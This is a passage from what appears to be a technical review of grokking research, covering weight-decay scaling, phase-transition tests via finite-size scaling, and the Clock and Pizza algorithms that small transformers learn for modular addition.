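The factor λ in front sets the speed. If λ is small, the bracket hardly depends on it, so halving the weight decay doubles the time to generalize. Halving the learning rate η also doubles the number of steps, because each step then covers half as much time. The number of steps needed is therefore about C/(ηλ) for some constant C. In a sweep where every run lasts T steps, networks generalize if

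ηλ > C/T

A map of learning rate against weight decay will therefore show a boundary along which their product is constant. The boundary depends on T, so it shows which networks generalize within the training budget. Networks just below it would generalize with more training.

Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 23 by training 1,890 transformers for 60,000 steps each, one for every combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays. At small weight decays, the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, was constant along the boundary between memorization and grokking, at about 1.69 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by 60,000 steps gives C = 1.01. Among the networks that generalized, the median value of ηλ times the number of steps to reach 80% validation accuracy was 0.92. The boundary therefore lies about where a typical network would need all 60,000 steps to reach that accuracy.

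Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, so a weight that the training examples do nothing to maintain falls to about 37% of its original size after 1/(ηλ) steps. With C at about 1, the boundary therefore separates runs that were long enough for weight decay to remove much of the unneeded weight from runs that were too short.

A second map, of 7,560 simpler networks trained for 24,000 steps, also had a boundary close to a constant product, with C = 2.6. On logarithmic axes, the boundary's slope at small weight decays was −1.17, compared with −1 for exact inverse proportionality. Pracher and colleagues used one seed for all networks and one value of T for each map. Training the same networks ten times as long would be a more direct test, and should move the boundary to a product ten times smaller.

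This contrasts with Kataria's conjecture that memorization is stable below a weight decay of about 1.0. The maps of Pracher and colleagues show a slanted boundary, whereas a fixed critical value would put the boundary at the same weight decay for every learning rate and training length. Pracher and colleagues used plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss, so their results do not rule out a fixed value in Kataria's networks. However, the generalization times that Kataria and Xu measured with AdamW also suggest that the boundary depends on the training budget rather than on a fixed value.

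The spectral theory does include a fixed upper limit on weight decay. Strong weight decay lowers the value at which Λ stops growing, and if that value is too low for generalization, more training will not help. For the simpler networks, Pracher and colleagues put this limit at a weight decay of 0.0007. The evidence for the exact value is weak, because they derived it from the fitted curve rather than measuring it, and 0.0007 is also the upper end of the range they fitted. In the fit, the response at the start of the slow phase and the response needed for generalization differ by only 0.03%, and the curve matches the observed times only with an additional factor of about 25. Pracher and colleagues treat the fitted responses as effective values and do not claim that they measure real changes in the network.

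A perfect match to the slanted boundary would not establish the mechanism, because the same relationship between time, learning rate and weight decay occurs in linear models, whose features never change, as Pracher and colleagues point out. To test the role of changing features, they trained 40 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights and training examples, but for the first 3,000 steps, one was pushed towards the kernel of a network already trained on the task. These networks reached 50% validation accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. The experiment shows that a better kernel early in training shortens the delay, but the intervention altered many patterns at once and may have had other effects.

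### Misaligned low-loss regions

Tian and colleagues consider all possible settings of a network's weights. One region of these settings has low loss on the training examples, another has low loss on the validation examples, and the two regions overlap. A network that enters the overlap directly shows comprehension. A network that enters the training region outside the overlap has memorized, and it groks if it later moves into the overlap. This account gives no formula for the boundary.

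Movement can continue after the network has classified every training example correctly, because its loss is still above zero. In one run by Tian and colleagues, the training loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 between that point and generalization. Weight decay and the learning rate affect the route, but they regard the mismatch between the regions as the root cause of grokking.

Grokking then requires training examples that contain enough information to determine the task, but too little, relative to the network's capacity, to make the regions coincide. Tian and colleagues found no grokking for xʸ modulo 1997, and suggested that the regions already coincided by the time there was enough data to learn the task. An easier task should be learnable with less data, and grokking did appear when the modulus was 997.

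The explanation is difficult to test because it does not define information or capacity numerically. If the map at modulus 997 had shown no grokking, Tian and colleagues could have explained this by assuming that the task was still too hard. The claim that aligned regions rule out grokking is also true almost by definition, because if the two regions coincide, any network with a low training loss also has a low validation loss.

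Tian and colleagues also tried to measure the mismatch by training networks to lower the loss on one half of the data while raising it on the other. With x and y below 97, the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on the first half and nearly 0% on the second. As the limit rose to 1997, both accuracies fell to almost zero. This could mean that the mismatch shrank, but they acknowledge that the networks may have failed to train.

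The clearest result from Tian and colleagues is still that keeping a + b and b + a in the same half of the data prevented grokking. Circuit efficiency can explain this too. A network that stores one answer for both orders has about 2,400 answers to memorize in such a training set, but about 3,500 in a random half of the table, so memorizing is more efficient when the pairs stay together. The split might also only delay grokking. Tian and colleagues trained for 150,000 epochs without weight decay, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' networks took millions of epochs to generalize even with weight decay.

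### Grokking without weight decay

Circuit efficiency and the spectral theory both depend on weight decay, but networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their circuit efficiency explanation and accept that it is incomplete. The spectral theory's formula C/(ηλ) becomes infinite when the weight decay λ is zero, so it cannot account for these cases either.

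Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced grokking using plain gradient descent without regularization. Their main example is a two-layer network that learns a polynomial. The network starts in a "lazy" regime, where its weights change so little that it has to fit the training examples with the features its random initial weights provide. These features suit the task poorly, so the loss on unseen examples stays high. Later the network enters a "rich" regime, where its features change and it finds a solution that generalizes.

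Experimenters can control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the training examples, and the features hardly change. Kumar and colleagues could induce or remove grokking by adjusting this constant, including in networks trained on modular addition. They expect grokking if the initial features match the task poorly, the network starts out lazy, and the dataset is of intermediate size. With too little data, the network never generalizes, and with a lot of data, its test loss falls together with its training loss.

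Pracher and colleagues also describe grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training, but in their theory the error left by weight decay drives it. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the ordinary training error is enough to drive the transition.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why networks without weight decay often fail to grok. After a network has fitted its training examples, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores without changing its answers. This scaling delays generalization. Eventually the correct score is so far ahead that the computer rounds the other answers' contribution to zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, with 97 possible answers, this happens when the correct score leads the others by a little over 21. The calculated loss on that example is then exactly zero, and the example has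 almost no further effect on training.

Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns scores into probabilities. When they replaced that function with one that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay or other regularization. Networks also generalized quickly when trained with a method they designed to remove the part of each step that only scales up the scores. A network that never generalizes at zero weight decay may therefore have stopped learning because of rounding. If so, weight decay helps by keeping the scores small, whether or not the generalizing circuit is more efficient.

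Ungrokking remains strong evidence for circuit efficiency where weight decay is present, and these results do not refute it there. But they show that grokking does not require a penalty on large weights. A data boundary doesn't require one either, since Tian and colleagues found theirs in networks without weight decay. Without a penalty, Varma and colleagues' comparison of circuit efficiency gives no critical dataset size, so either something else favoured the general rule or the networks below the boundary would have generalized with more training.

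Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a weak bias toward efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. If so, the time to generalize should stop growing once weight decay is so low that this bias dominates. Xu's results show no sign of this. As weight decay fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the time grew slightly faster than in inverse proportion, and the networks without weight decay did not generalize at all. Softmax collapse could have hidden the effect in those networks. Repeating the sweep down to zero weight decay with the modified function of Prieto and colleagues would show whether the time levels off.

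## Testing whether a grokking boundary is a true phase transition

Theories of grokking differ on both where the boundary lies and what type of change happens there. One group of physicists derives a first-order transition, another compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass, and many researchers call it a "phase transition" simply because accuracy rises steeply. Physicists test such claims with finite-size scaling, which compares systems of different sizes.

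### Why one steep curve is not enough

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare and tracked the words in its output. Several statistics changed together early in training, and they called this a phase transition. The change may be real, but testing one model cannot show whether a larger one would change more sharply. Model size matters because the underlying laws are usually smooth, and a true jump appears only when very many parts act together, as Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) explain in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*.

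A vote illustrates the effect of size. Suppose each voter independently votes yes with probability q. If q is 0.55, the chance of a yes majority is 63% with 11 voters, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001. If q is 0.5, the chance is 50% for any odd number of voters. If we plot the chance against q, the curve therefore gets steeper as the number of voters grows, and the curves for different sizes all cross at q = 0.5. A single curve would show the chance rising with q, but not the steepening or the crossing.

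To establish a phase transition, physicists need a variable that makes the system larger without changing its nature, and an order parameter to measure at each size. They check whether the curves for different sizes cross at one value of the control parameter, and whether fluctuations near that value keep growing with size. In a smooth crossover, the change stays gradual and the fluctuations level off, however large the system becomes.

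### A size and an order parameter for grokking

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, using the modulus p as the size variable. A larger p gives the network more numbers to tell apart without changing the task's structure, the network or the training procedure. They kept the network's width at 128 because widening it would change the system itself.

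The order parameter comes from the network's hidden numbers. Bi and colleagues fed each trained network up to 7,600 sums that it had not trained on, and recorded the 128 hidden numbers just before the output. They then found the directions along which these numbers varied most. The spectral contrast is

m = log(variation along the top five directions / variation along the rest)

If the top five directions hold 90% of the variation, m is log 9, or 2.2. If they hold 99%, m is 4.6. A network that spread its variation evenly over all 128 directions would have an m of −3.2. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 40 measurements of each run, so the test concerns the network's final state and doesn't measure the delay that defines grokking.

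They trained two-layer transformers with a weight decay of 1.0 for up to 40,000 steps. The main sweep covered 13 primes, ten data fractions and 50 seeds per condition, or 6,500 runs for addition. A second sweep added 3,300 runs at larger primes and closely spaced fractions. In the main sweep, the contrast rose gradually with the data fraction when p was small, and over a narrower range of fractions when p was large.

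| | Main sweep | Dense sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Data fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Average crossing | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference against a smooth crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest cumulant, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

### What the crossing means

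To find the crossings, Bi and colleagues calculated a Binder-like cumulant at each p and data fraction:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for an average over the 50 seeds. U depends on the shape of the distribution of m but not on its scale, since doubling every m leaves U unchanged. A crossing is a data fraction at which networks of two sizes have the same U, so by this measure their results vary across seeds in the same way. If the curves for all sizes cross near one fraction, networks of all those sizes share a boundary. The crossings clustered in both sweeps, and Bi and colleagues found no significant drift with p.

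The original Binder cumulant suits magnets, whose magnetization can point up or down. In a large magnet, the cumulant is 0 in the disordered phase and 2/3 in the ordered one. The contrast m lacks this up-down symmetry. If every seed gives the same positive m, U is 2/3 regardless of the value of m. U can therefore be near 2/3 on both sides of the boundary and dip in between, and two curves with dips can cross more than once. Bi and colleagues accept that the magnet's values do not apply to m, and they counted only crossings on what they call the "dominant branch."

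That selection involves some judgement. An earlier estimate from the main sweep put the crossing for addition at 0.411 instead of 0.390. The dense sweep's estimate of 0.418 is more precise because its fractions are 0.01 apart, whereas the main sweep has no fractions between 0.40 and 0.50. All three estimates agree to within the main sweep's spread and support a boundary at roughly 40% of the table for this network and training procedure.

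### Whether the fluctuations keep growing

Bi and colleagues next measured how much m varied between seeds, and took the largest variance at each p. They fitted these peaks with a power of p, which grows without limit, and with the curve 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra adjustable constants. Both formulas have two constants, so the difference in AIC depends only on how closely they fit. The power law's AIC was better by 11.4 in the main sweep and 16.8 in the dense one. If each prime contributed one peak, the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the main sweep and about 16 times in the dense one, which had only six points.

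This is strong evidence against that curve, but Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every possible crossover. The levelling curve can at most double when p doubles. If the peaks grew faster than that up to p = 397, the power law would fit better even if the growth stopped at p = 1,000. An S-shaped curve, which rises steeply before it levels off, would be harder to rule out.

The variance between seeds also differs from the thermal fluctuations of a magnet. Physicists multiply the variance of a magnet's average magnetization by the number of atoms, because the variance alone shrinks or stays level as the magnet grows. Bi and colleagues multiplied by the number of seeds, which was 50 at every size, so their peak can grow only if the variance itself grows. The contrast m has no upper limit, and its curves shifted upward for the largest primes, so some of the growth may reflect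 a wider range of m at large p. Rescaling m to the same range at each p before comparing the variances would show how much of the growth comes from that wider range.

Runs with different seeds also used the same training sums at each p and data fraction. The variance therefore includes the effects of initial weights and training order but not of the choice of training sums, which Tian and colleagues found can prevent grokking.

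Training length could also affect the result, since the step limit was the same for every p. With batches of 512 and 40% of the table, 40,000 steps go through each training sum about 18,000 times at p = 53 but only 325 times at p = 397. Repeating the dense sweep with ten times as many steps would show whether the crossing stays at 0.418. Bi and colleagues also point out that the fixed width of 128 might become the limiting factor at much larger p.

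### First-order or continuous

Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the transition was first-order or continuous. At a first-order transition, two phases can coexist, and the minimum of U often becomes strongly negative as the system grows. In the main sweep, the minimum extrapolated to near zero at infinite p, which suggests a continuous transition. In the dense sweep, the minima for the two largest primes were negative. But coexisting phases should split the 50 seeds into a low-m group and a high-m group, and Bi and colleagues found a single group at every condition they checked. A few runs far above the rest can make U negative even without coexistence.

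They also tried to measure critical exponents, the powers of p that describe how the transition sharpens. One method, which physicists call data collapse, stretches the horizontal axis by a power of p until the curves for all sizes overlap. Estimates of this power ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which sizes they compared. The largest prime is only about 7.5 times the smallest, a small range for such a fit.

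*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a collapse across 350 runs with p as the size, and the power that gives the best collapse is about 1/1.5 or 1/1.4, depending on the measurement. However, its curves plot test accuracy against training epochs, so they show when a network generalizes, not how much data it needs. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a collapse across eight sizes, but for the sizes of bursts in the training gradients. Verma considered a collapse with the number of weights as the size, but had only three values of weight decay across the three network sizes, too few to attempt one.

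A good collapse can also be consistent with more than one theory. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026), a study of networks with parts removed, collapses the same data about equally well using two formulas for different types of transition. It then uses an argument about the fitted exponents, which were unusually large, to choose between them.

### A first-order transition derived from theory

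Rubin and colleagues derived the type of transition for two small models, one that learns a cubic polynomial and one that learns modular addition. Both have a single hidden layer and learn by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise until they reach equilibrium. The probability of each setting of the weights then follows a known formula.

For the polynomial, the order parameter Φ measures how closely one neuron's weights align with the direction that determines the answer. In a large network its probability is proportional to

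exp(−d·S(Φ))

where d is the number of inputs and S is a function that does not grow with d. At first S is lowest at Φ = 0, so every neuron ignores the useful direction. As the noise falls or the data increase, S develops other low points, at values of Φ where the neuron has specialized. The transition begins when these become as low as the one at zero. If one low point is 0.05 higher than another, its peak probability is about 61% of the other's at d = 10 and practically zero at d = 1,000. This is why the transition sharpens with size.

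The neurons do not all specialize at once, because when some do, the network's error falls and the others gain less from specializing. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a shrinking container, where each droplet that forms relieves the pressure that produced it. Under a range of conditions, the network therefore contains both specialized and unspecialized neurons. In their calculation for addition modulo 401, this mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error drops by 30% in between.

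For the polynomial, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. As they increased the inputs, width and data together, the change became sharper and the measured distribution of Φ approached the predicted one. For modular addition, they solved the equations numerically and noted that the specialized weights match the cosine waves in an earlier study of the same network. That calculation uses every sum in the table, so it has no held-out sums and no memorization. The theory therefore addresses when useful features appear more directly than it addresses the delay in grokking. They also added an unusual weight penalty to keep the equations solvable, although a more natural one gave similar results.

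The single group of seeds found by Bi and colleagues is at most weak evidence against this theory. Rubin and colleagues predict that specialized and unspecialized neurons coexist within one network. If about 30% of neurons specialized in every network, all 50 seeds would have similar values of m. Measuring individual neurons near the boundary would be a more direct test.

### Grokking as glass relaxation

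Glass forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. The molecules then relax, moving very slowly towards a more stable arrangement. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a network memorizes because training lowers the loss too quickly, and generalizes later through a similar slow relaxation.

They tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on half of the table for p = 67. For each combination of training loss and test accuracy, they estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that produce it. To keep the network from getting stuck, their sampling method pushes it away from combinations it has already visited. The entropy map for addition took 60 million updates, or roughly 6,000 GPU hours.

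They reasoned that a first-order transition between memorization and generalization would create a barrier, a band of intermediate accuracies with a very small volume. They found no barrier for addition or for x² + y, the two tasks on which the network grokked. At low training loss, networks that generalized well occupied the largest volume, and the accuracy at which the volume was largest changed continuously with the loss. They thought the network took a long time to reach these high-volume states because the gradients are tiny once it has fitted the training examples. When they held the overall size of the weights at a suitable value, the delay mostly disappeared and training stayed close to the states of highest entropy.

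Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition and that their results overturn those of Rubin and colleagues, though they suggest that different networks and data may explain the conflict. Their continuous curve doesn't rule out a first-order transition with a mixed phase, because they treat the training loss as energy, and such a transition can be continuous as a function of energy. For example, when a block of ice at 0 °C absorbs heat, the melted share rises continuously with the block's energy, although it jumps as a function of temperature.

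The missing barrier is better evidence, but it applies to only one data fraction, 0.5. This is above the boundary of Bi and colleagues, where the generalizing state may already be the only stable one. Each point on the entropy map also combines all networks with the same loss and accuracy, which could hide a barrier between two groups of them. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adds that the entropy analysis does not directly describe how the weights move.

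The results of Bi and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues can therefore both be right. A network's final state could change sharply at a certain data fraction, while a network above that fraction still takes a long time to reach that state.

### Could the measurement create the jump?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many sudden gains in larger language models come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right independently with probability q, it gets the whole answer right with probability q⁵. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average number of correct tokens rises from 2.5 to 4.5, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%.

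Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by counting wrong tokens, and the apparent jump became a smooth improvement. With larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed jumps came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

In later work, some jumps remained even after the score was changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous scores on two multiple-choice tests and still found that performance began to improve only below a certain training loss. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists cases where networks of the same size split into two groups depending on the seed.

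In modular addition, the answer is a single token, so the q⁵ calculation does not apply. Accuracy is still all-or-nothing for each sum, because an answer counts as correct if its score is the highest, even by a tiny margin. The spectral contrast of Bi and colleagues avoids this by using hidden numbers instead of answers, but it exaggerates changes when the top five directions already hold nearly all the variation. As their share goes from 99% to 99.9%, m rises from 4.6 to 6.9, which is more than it rises between 50% and 90%.

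The comparison across sizes answers Schaeffer and colleagues better than the internal measurement does. If the underlying change were equally gradual at every p, a fixed formula would distort every curve in the same way and could not make the curves steeper at larger sizes. Longer answers steepen the accuracy curve near q = 1, but q⁵ and q¹⁰ never cross between 0 and 1, so this artefact would not produce a shared crossing either. The objection still partly applies here only because the range of m may change with p.

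### What a shared boundary leaves open

Finite-size scaling shows that a boundary is sharp and that systems of different sizes share it, whatever the systems are made of. Near their critical points, water and certain magnets follow the same scaling laws with the same exponents, although water consists of moving molecules and the magnets consist of aligned atoms. The voters' curves sharpen and cross even though the voters do not influence each other.

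A sudden change during training is also weak evidence about the mechanism. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion between Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry argues that a partly formed circuit gives training a clear direction for strengthening it, so its growth speeds up until it is complete. If so, almost any useful circuit would appear suddenly.

The position of a shared boundary helps to compare theories. The parallelogram count predicts a critical fraction that falls as p grows, which does not fit a crossing near 0.4 at every size. Tian and colleagues found that a network needs to see about 65 to 68% of the pairs a + b and b + a in at least one order. A random 41.8% of the table covers about 66% of these pairs at any large p, so this explanation predicts both a shared boundary and roughly the right position. It also predicts that subtraction needs more data, because reversing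 the numbers changes the answer. Bi and colleagues found a higher crossing for subtraction, 0.465, against 0.431 for multiplication and 0.411 for addition in the same analysis. But these differences are no larger than the spread of the crossings, and other training procedures produce generalization from 30% of the table, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The contrast measures how much of the variation lies along the top five directions, but not what those directions represent, so it cannot show how the networks above the boundary perform addition. Bi and colleagues chose it over the strengths of particular waves partly because it requires no assumptions about the circuit.

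## Maps of which algorithm a network learns for modular addition

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a boundary between networks that had all solved modular addition but seemed to use different algorithms. The apparent algorithm depended on a network's width and the strength of its attention. The two main algorithms, Clock and Pizza, both place the numbers on a circle but combine the two inputs differently.

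### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues had already worked out the Clock algorithm from the weights of a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023).

The network first places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 360° · k/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. On a clock face, p is 12 and k is 1, so each number is 30° further round than the last.

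Next, the network adds the two angles. Because it has coordinates rather than angles, this requires multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, each possible answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

For 5 + 10 modulo 12, 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.50), and 10 is at 300°, or (0.50, −0.87). The formulas give the point (0, 1), which is at 90°, the position of 3. The answer 3 scores 1, and its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87.

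With a single circle, the numbers next to the correct answer score almost as high as the answer itself. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies and added their scores. Each frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so wrong answers that score well on one circle usually score badly on another.

A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also found the sine and cosine of w(a + b) in the combined output of the neurons. These are strong tests of what the neurons produce, but they provide little evidence about how the network carries out the multiplication.

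### The Pizza algorithm

A Pizza network uses the same circle but averages the two positions. The average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, at the point

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor gives the direction, which is half the total angle. The first sets the distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The network then doubles the angle and scores each answer c, which gives

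|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 5 + 10, the average is (−0.18, −0.18), which is at 225° and 0.26 from the centre. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, so the answer is again 3. For 1 + 2, the average is (0.68, 0.68), which is at 45° and 0.97 from the centre, and doubling the angle also gives 90°. The averages of all pairs with the answer 3 lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle gives 90° on either half of that line.

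The network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs. If the average is (x, y), then |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 are approximately the coordinates after doubling. For 5 + 10, these expressions equal 0 and 0.26. A network can easily compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock: correct answer | Clock: its neighbours | Pizza: correct answer | Pizza: its neighbours |
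|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 5 + 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle. Their average is the centre, where the lines for all answers cross, so it contains no information about their sum. Adding angles always gives a point on the circle, so Clock scores do not depend on the difference a − b.

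Zhong and colleagues used the modulus 59, so no pairs are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces the problem. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when they kept only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

### The sweep of width and attention

In an ordinary transformer, attention gives each input a weight that depends on the inputs themselves. Attention can therefore multiply one number's coordinates by a quantity derived from the other number, as the Clock algorithm requires. Zhong and colleagues weakened this effect by replacing each table of attention weights M with

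αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table of ones. They call α the attention rate. At α = 1 the transformer is ordinary. At α = 0 every input has a weight of 1, so attention only adds.

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the addition table. In one sweep, they fixed the width at 128 and chose the attention rate at random between 0 and 1. In another, they also varied the width from 32 to 512. They don't report how many networks they trained. Most networks reached 100% validation accuracy, and the researchers discarded the rest.

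Zhong and colleagues also left out networks whose embeddings did not form circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, so the main map describes about a third of them. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves in three dimensions, and they did not work out how those networks add. Only 6 to 12% of the networks with two to four layers had circular embeddings.

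To label the circular networks automatically, they used two order parameters:

- Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a score of slightly moving the first number's embedding with that of moving the second's. It is 1 if the effects are always in the same direction. Pizza uses only the average, so its value should be close to 1. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving one number depends on where the other is.
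- Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference a − b accounts for nearly all the variation, as in Pizza, and near 1 if it accounts for hardly any.

A typical Pizza network had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 0.33 and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.

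Clock networks dominated at high attention rates and Pizza networks at low ones. The boundary between them was a nearly straight line on the map, and it lay at higher attention rates for wider networks. The pattern was much the same with a different activation function, separate embeddings for the two inputs, or an equals sign added to the input.

Zhong and colleagues describe the transition as both sharp and continuous. They suspect that some networks near the boundary use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. The line on the map cannot be used to tell whether the transition is sharp or continuous, because it comes from a statistical fit that splits the runs at a distance irrelevance of 0.6. Elsewhere, they put the usual limit for Pizza at 0.4. All the networks in the sweep used the same modulus, so Bi and colleagues' finite-size test cannot be applied to them.

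### Why attention strength matters

Zhong and colleagues attribute the boundary to the relative importance of attention and the linear layers, which form weighted sums of their inputs. Strong attention lets the network multiply, which favours Clock. Widening the network makes its linear layers more capable, but each attention weight is still a single number, so the network needs a higher attention rate to learn Clock.

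This explains the direction of the boundary, but not its position. When Zhong and colleagues trained transformers of width 1,024 with full attention, they obtained a Pizza network after several attempts. That fits the slope of the boundary and shows that full attention does not rule out Pizza. They also followed the training of an ordinary transformer, in which a pattern resembling Pizza appeared early and then faded. The explanation would need to show why Pizza fades during training at some widths and attention rates and not at others. For superposition, Elhage and colleagues could calculate the loss of each arrangement and find where the two were equal, but Zhong and colleagues have no such calculation for Clock and Pizza.

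The low end of the attention axis is easier to explain, because at an attention rate of 0 the neurons receive little apart from the sum of the two embeddings. When the two inputs are at opposite positions on a circle, those positions sum to zero whatever the answer is, so the scores from that circle have to depend on a − b. Much of the difference in gradient symmetricity also follows from the architecture. If only the sum reaches the neurons, making the same change to either embedding has the same effect, whatever the neurons then compute.

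Zhong and colleagues' side experiment on simpler networks without attention supports this account. A version that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them had a very high distance irrelevance. Strong linear layers therefore do not lead to Pizza unless the network also adds the embeddings before its first ReLU.

### What the neurons do

The absolute-value formula for doubling an angle needs only a few neurons. In one network they examined, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons for a single circle, but they showed only that the neurons' combined output approximated the doubled angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked why so many neurons together produce this result.

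They studied transformers with constant attention and found that each neuron responds most strongly to averages in one direction φ, while its output weights correspond to the angle 2φ. The directions are spread around the circle. With very many neurons, their sum would become the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

taken over a full turn of φ. Each neuron contributes roughly one thin rectangle to the area under this curve. In the main network, the sum differed from the integral by only 3 to 5%. Of 151 networks with different seeds, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in every neuron, and for 82% of the circles in those networks, the errors were below 10%.

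Yip and colleagues then fitted both score formulas to the main network's scores. The Clock formula fit better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula, even though the network had constant attention and so should have been a Pizza network.

The cause was a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

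which is largest for opposite numbers, where the Pizza score vanishes. Suppose that this term is 0.4 times as strong as the Pizza term. The factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) then varies only between 0.40 and 0.71, instead of between 0 and 1, so the scores depend much less on the difference between the inputs.

Zhong and colleagues had found circles that produce the same term, but these contributed little in their trained network. They suspected that weight decay removes such circles late in training. That could explain the difference, since they used a weight decay of 2 and Yip and colleagues used 0.01.

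The result weakens the evidence for separate algorithms in two ways. First, the 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues reported for the Clock formula does not show which algorithm the network uses, since a network that averages its inputs can fit that formula even better. Second, distance irrelevance depends only on the scores, so a strong second wave could move a network towards the Clock side of the map even though it still begins by averaging.

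### One scheme for both kinds of network

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out the same, more general scheme. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one modular sum with several that have smaller moduli. For example, to find 5 + 10 modulo 12, we can take the remainders of the sum when divided by 3 and by 4, which are 0 and 3. The answer is 3, the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders.

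A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split up in this way, but networks can do something similar. A neuron with a given frequency responds to a group of numbers close together on its circle and favours a corresponding group of answers. Another frequency produces different groups. With enough frequencies, the correct answer is the only one they all favour.

The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By the formula of McCracken and colleagues, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 to give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than 10% of the maximum score. Eight are enough for a modulus of 5,900. The number of frequencies also grew logarithmically in trained networks, whether they had constant attention, ordinary attention or no attention.

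They tested the scheme on networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% across much of the range of training conditions. Deeper layers of the transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may differ within this scheme. They compare this to breadth-first search, a graph algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. Their proof shows that any neuron whose response is a wave fits their description of the scheme, so the shared scheme follows almost directly from finding waves in both kinds of network.

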